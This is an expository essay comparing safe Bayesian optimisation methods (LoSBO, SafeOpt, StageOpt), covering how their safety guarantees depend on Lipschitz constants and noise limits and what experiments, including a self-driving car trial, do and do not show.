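These settings also explain why LoSBO almost always started. It can certify a neighbouring input if the reading exceeds the threshold by 0.02 plus the possible drop over one grid step. SafeOpt with B = 10 initially needed about 1.0 plus that drop. Much of LoSBO's advantage comes from a noise limit, E, that was very small compared with SafeOpt's band around a single reading. With noisier measurements, E would be larger and the advantage smaller, because SafeOpt can average repeated readings, which LoSBO's safety rule does not allow.

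### What the comparison does not test

LoSBO was given a Lipschitz constant that was almost exactly right. Fiedler and colleagues evaluated each test function on a fine grid, took its steepest slope and multiplied it by 1.1 to allow for the gaps in the grid. A user who doesn't know the function can't do this. The theorem already rules out unsafe trials when L and E are valid, so the zeros in LoSBO's row confirm that the implementation matches the theorem, but they provide no evidence about how often an engineer's value for L would be valid.

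Some of the paper's experiments test SafeOpt with a wrong B, but none tests LoSBO with an L that is too small. The experiments with wrong length scales and wrong kernels change only the model that guides LoSBO's search. A further algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid of candidate inputs and can handle functions of up to ten variables, but in its benchmark tests L again comes from evaluating the true function on a fine grid.

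The proof implies that, if the noise limit is correct, LoSBO can make an unsafe trial only if the function falls at an average rate greater than L between a measured input and the new one. Setting L too low is therefore harmless where the function changes slowly, but can lead to unsafe trials where it falls steeply towards the threshold, as in the earlier example of Lipschitz interpolation with a stated constant of 2 and a true constant of 4.

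The search rule makes such a trial more likely because LoSBO measures the candidate with the widest band, which tends to lie far from earlier readings, at the edge of the safe set. At that edge, the safety condition leaves no slack and an error in L matters most.

Bottero and colleagues varied the Lipschitz constant L in a version of StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then searches it for the best input. In their version, the Gaussian process decides which inputs are safe, and L only helps to choose inputs whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. One test function was e^(−x) + 0.05, which is far above the safety threshold of zero on the left and comes close to it on the right.

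When L was too small, StageOpt treated almost every input as useful and wasted measurements on the left, where the function was clearly safe. When L was too large, it found no useful inputs once the predicted values came close to the threshold. Both errors slowed the search. The experiment does not show whether a small L makes LoSBO unsafe, because L did not affect safety in this version of StageOpt.

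An excessive L can also stop LoSBO. Suppose a reading is 0.5 above the threshold, E is 0.02 and the candidate inputs are 0.05 apart. With L = 5, LoSBO certifies everything within 0.096 and can move to the neighbouring candidates. With L = 10, it certifies only up to 0.048, which doesn't reach them, so the search never starts. In the journal version of their paper, Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a very conservative Lipschitz bound inhibits exploration just as a conservative norm bound does, and say this is unavoidable with any quantitative assumption made in advance. The table has no row for LoSBO with an L two or four times too large, so it does not show how quickly performance would decline.

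LoSBO also lacks a guarantee that it will find a good input. SafeOpt's proof of this relies on the interaction between the confidence band and the safe set, which LoSBO separates. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore properly, though they met none in their experiments. It follows from the definitions that this could happen if the model's upper limit is wrongly too low near the edge of the safe set, because LoSBO then excludes those inputs from measurement and may settle on a mediocre one. The proposed remedy is to adjust β when the results are unsatisfactory, which is permissible because neither β nor the kernel model affects LoSBO's safety.

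### A test on a real car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) were the first to use a LoSBO-type algorithm on a real machine. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, they tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed track at about 55 km/h. Their version handles several safety requirements and adds an input to the safe set only if it passes the check for each. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. Some controllers that followed the curves closely made the car oscillate on the straight, so there was also a limit on its yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis). This had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 metre on the straight.

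In simulation, the Lipschitz constants were estimated by evaluating a grid of settings and combining the results with expert knowledge. The constants were 10 for the distance requirement and 3 for the yaw-rate requirement, with each setting scaled to run from 0 to 1. There were no violations in 100 runs of each experiment. The baseline version of SafeOpt had none either, even without a valid norm bound, so the simulation could not show that the new algorithm was safer.

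For the real car, the values came from expert knowledge and simulation. The first experiment tuned one setting over 15 trials with constants of 4 and 1.5. The second tuned three settings over 13 trials with constants of 10 and 1.5. No trial violated either requirement, and the tracking measure improved by 70% in the first experiment and by a further 28% in the second.

These results show that the method can work on hardware within a small number of trials, but they are weak evidence that the constants were valid. Even if the 28 trials had been independent, the absence of failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 10%. The constant for the yaw rate was also half the one used in simulation, and halving it doubles every distance that this requirement certifies. If the car's true constant was 2, the guarantee did not hold and the trials happened not to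 reveal it.

Communication faults also sent some false readings to the optimiser during the experiments. Menn and colleagues regard the absence of violations as a sign of robustness in realistic conditions. But the safety proof covers errors in a reading only up to E, so it does not guarantee the safety of inputs certified using any false reading that was off by more than that.

Menn and colleagues mention earlier work in which a form of safe Bayesian optimisation tuned one parameter of a race car and some violations occurred. The difference between the two outcomes cannot be attributed to the safety rule, because the cars, tasks and speeds also differed.

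### Interpretable assumptions and verified ones

Researchers disagree about what to do with a constant that nobody can confirm. Fiedler and colleagues hold that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and relate to what they know, and that practitioners should judge these assumptions case by case. In their view, a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit meet this standard, but an RKHS norm bound does not. Menn and colleagues add that such assumptions typically cannot be proved, so the realistic aim is for experts to be able to judge their plausibility.

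Others have found the Lipschitz constant itself to be the obstacle. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, a survey of 18 algorithms by Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), lists how to estimate an unknown Lipschitz constant as an open question. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues remark in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) that an accurate estimate may be hard to obtain in real applications and that errors can harm the safe region. They therefore offer a variant of StageOpt that determines safety from the Gaussian process alone. This variant does not need the Lipschitz constant, but its safety still depends on β, and thus on the norm bound that LoSBO was designed to avoid.

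Tokmak and colleagues reasonably object that both of LoSBO's constants are unknown and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. They prefer to estimate B during the search. Fiedler and colleagues, also reasonably, object to proposals of this kind because estimating a constant requires measurements, which must be safe before the constant is known.

Part of the disagreement is about different applications. Fiedler and colleagues are concerned with machines and patients, where a single unsafe trial could do serious harm. If a crash only spoils an experiment, they say, an algorithm that tolerates a few crashes is better because it can explore more boldly. Conformal methods, which control the rate of unsafe trials without a norm bound, also suit such experiments. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt with a fixed β does too, since in practice it behaves cautiously but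 gives no strict guarantee.

An assumption can be easy to interpret without having been verified, and this matters when requirements are strict. A yaw-rate constant of 3 means that moving one controller setting across its whole range changes the highest yaw rate by at most 3 radians per second. An engineer can picture this, look for a counterexample in a simulator and ask a colleague whether it is plausible. With an RKHS norm of 10, the engineer has no such starting point. But a constant of 1.5 is as easy to interpret as 3, and if the true value is 2, only 3 is valid.

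L and the noise limit are interpretable, which helps users find errors in them, sometimes from the data of a LoSBO run. If two readings differ by more than L and the noise limit together allow, at least one of the two is wrong, and the user should stop. This check can come too late, because an unsafe trial may be the first sign that L was too small. If the noise limit is correct, every unsafe trial in LoSBO is due to that error.

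The absence of a failure probability in LoSBO's theorem also does not make LoSBO safer than a method with one. The theorem excludes unsafe trials if L and E are valid, so if an engineer is only 80% sure that they are, it supports no more than 80% confidence in a safe run. The method of Tokmak and colleagues has a stated figure of about 89%, which must also be reduced for any doubt about whether the machine resembles the simulated functions. Comparing the two methods requires judging which assumption is more likely to be true of the machine in question, and neither theorem establishes this.
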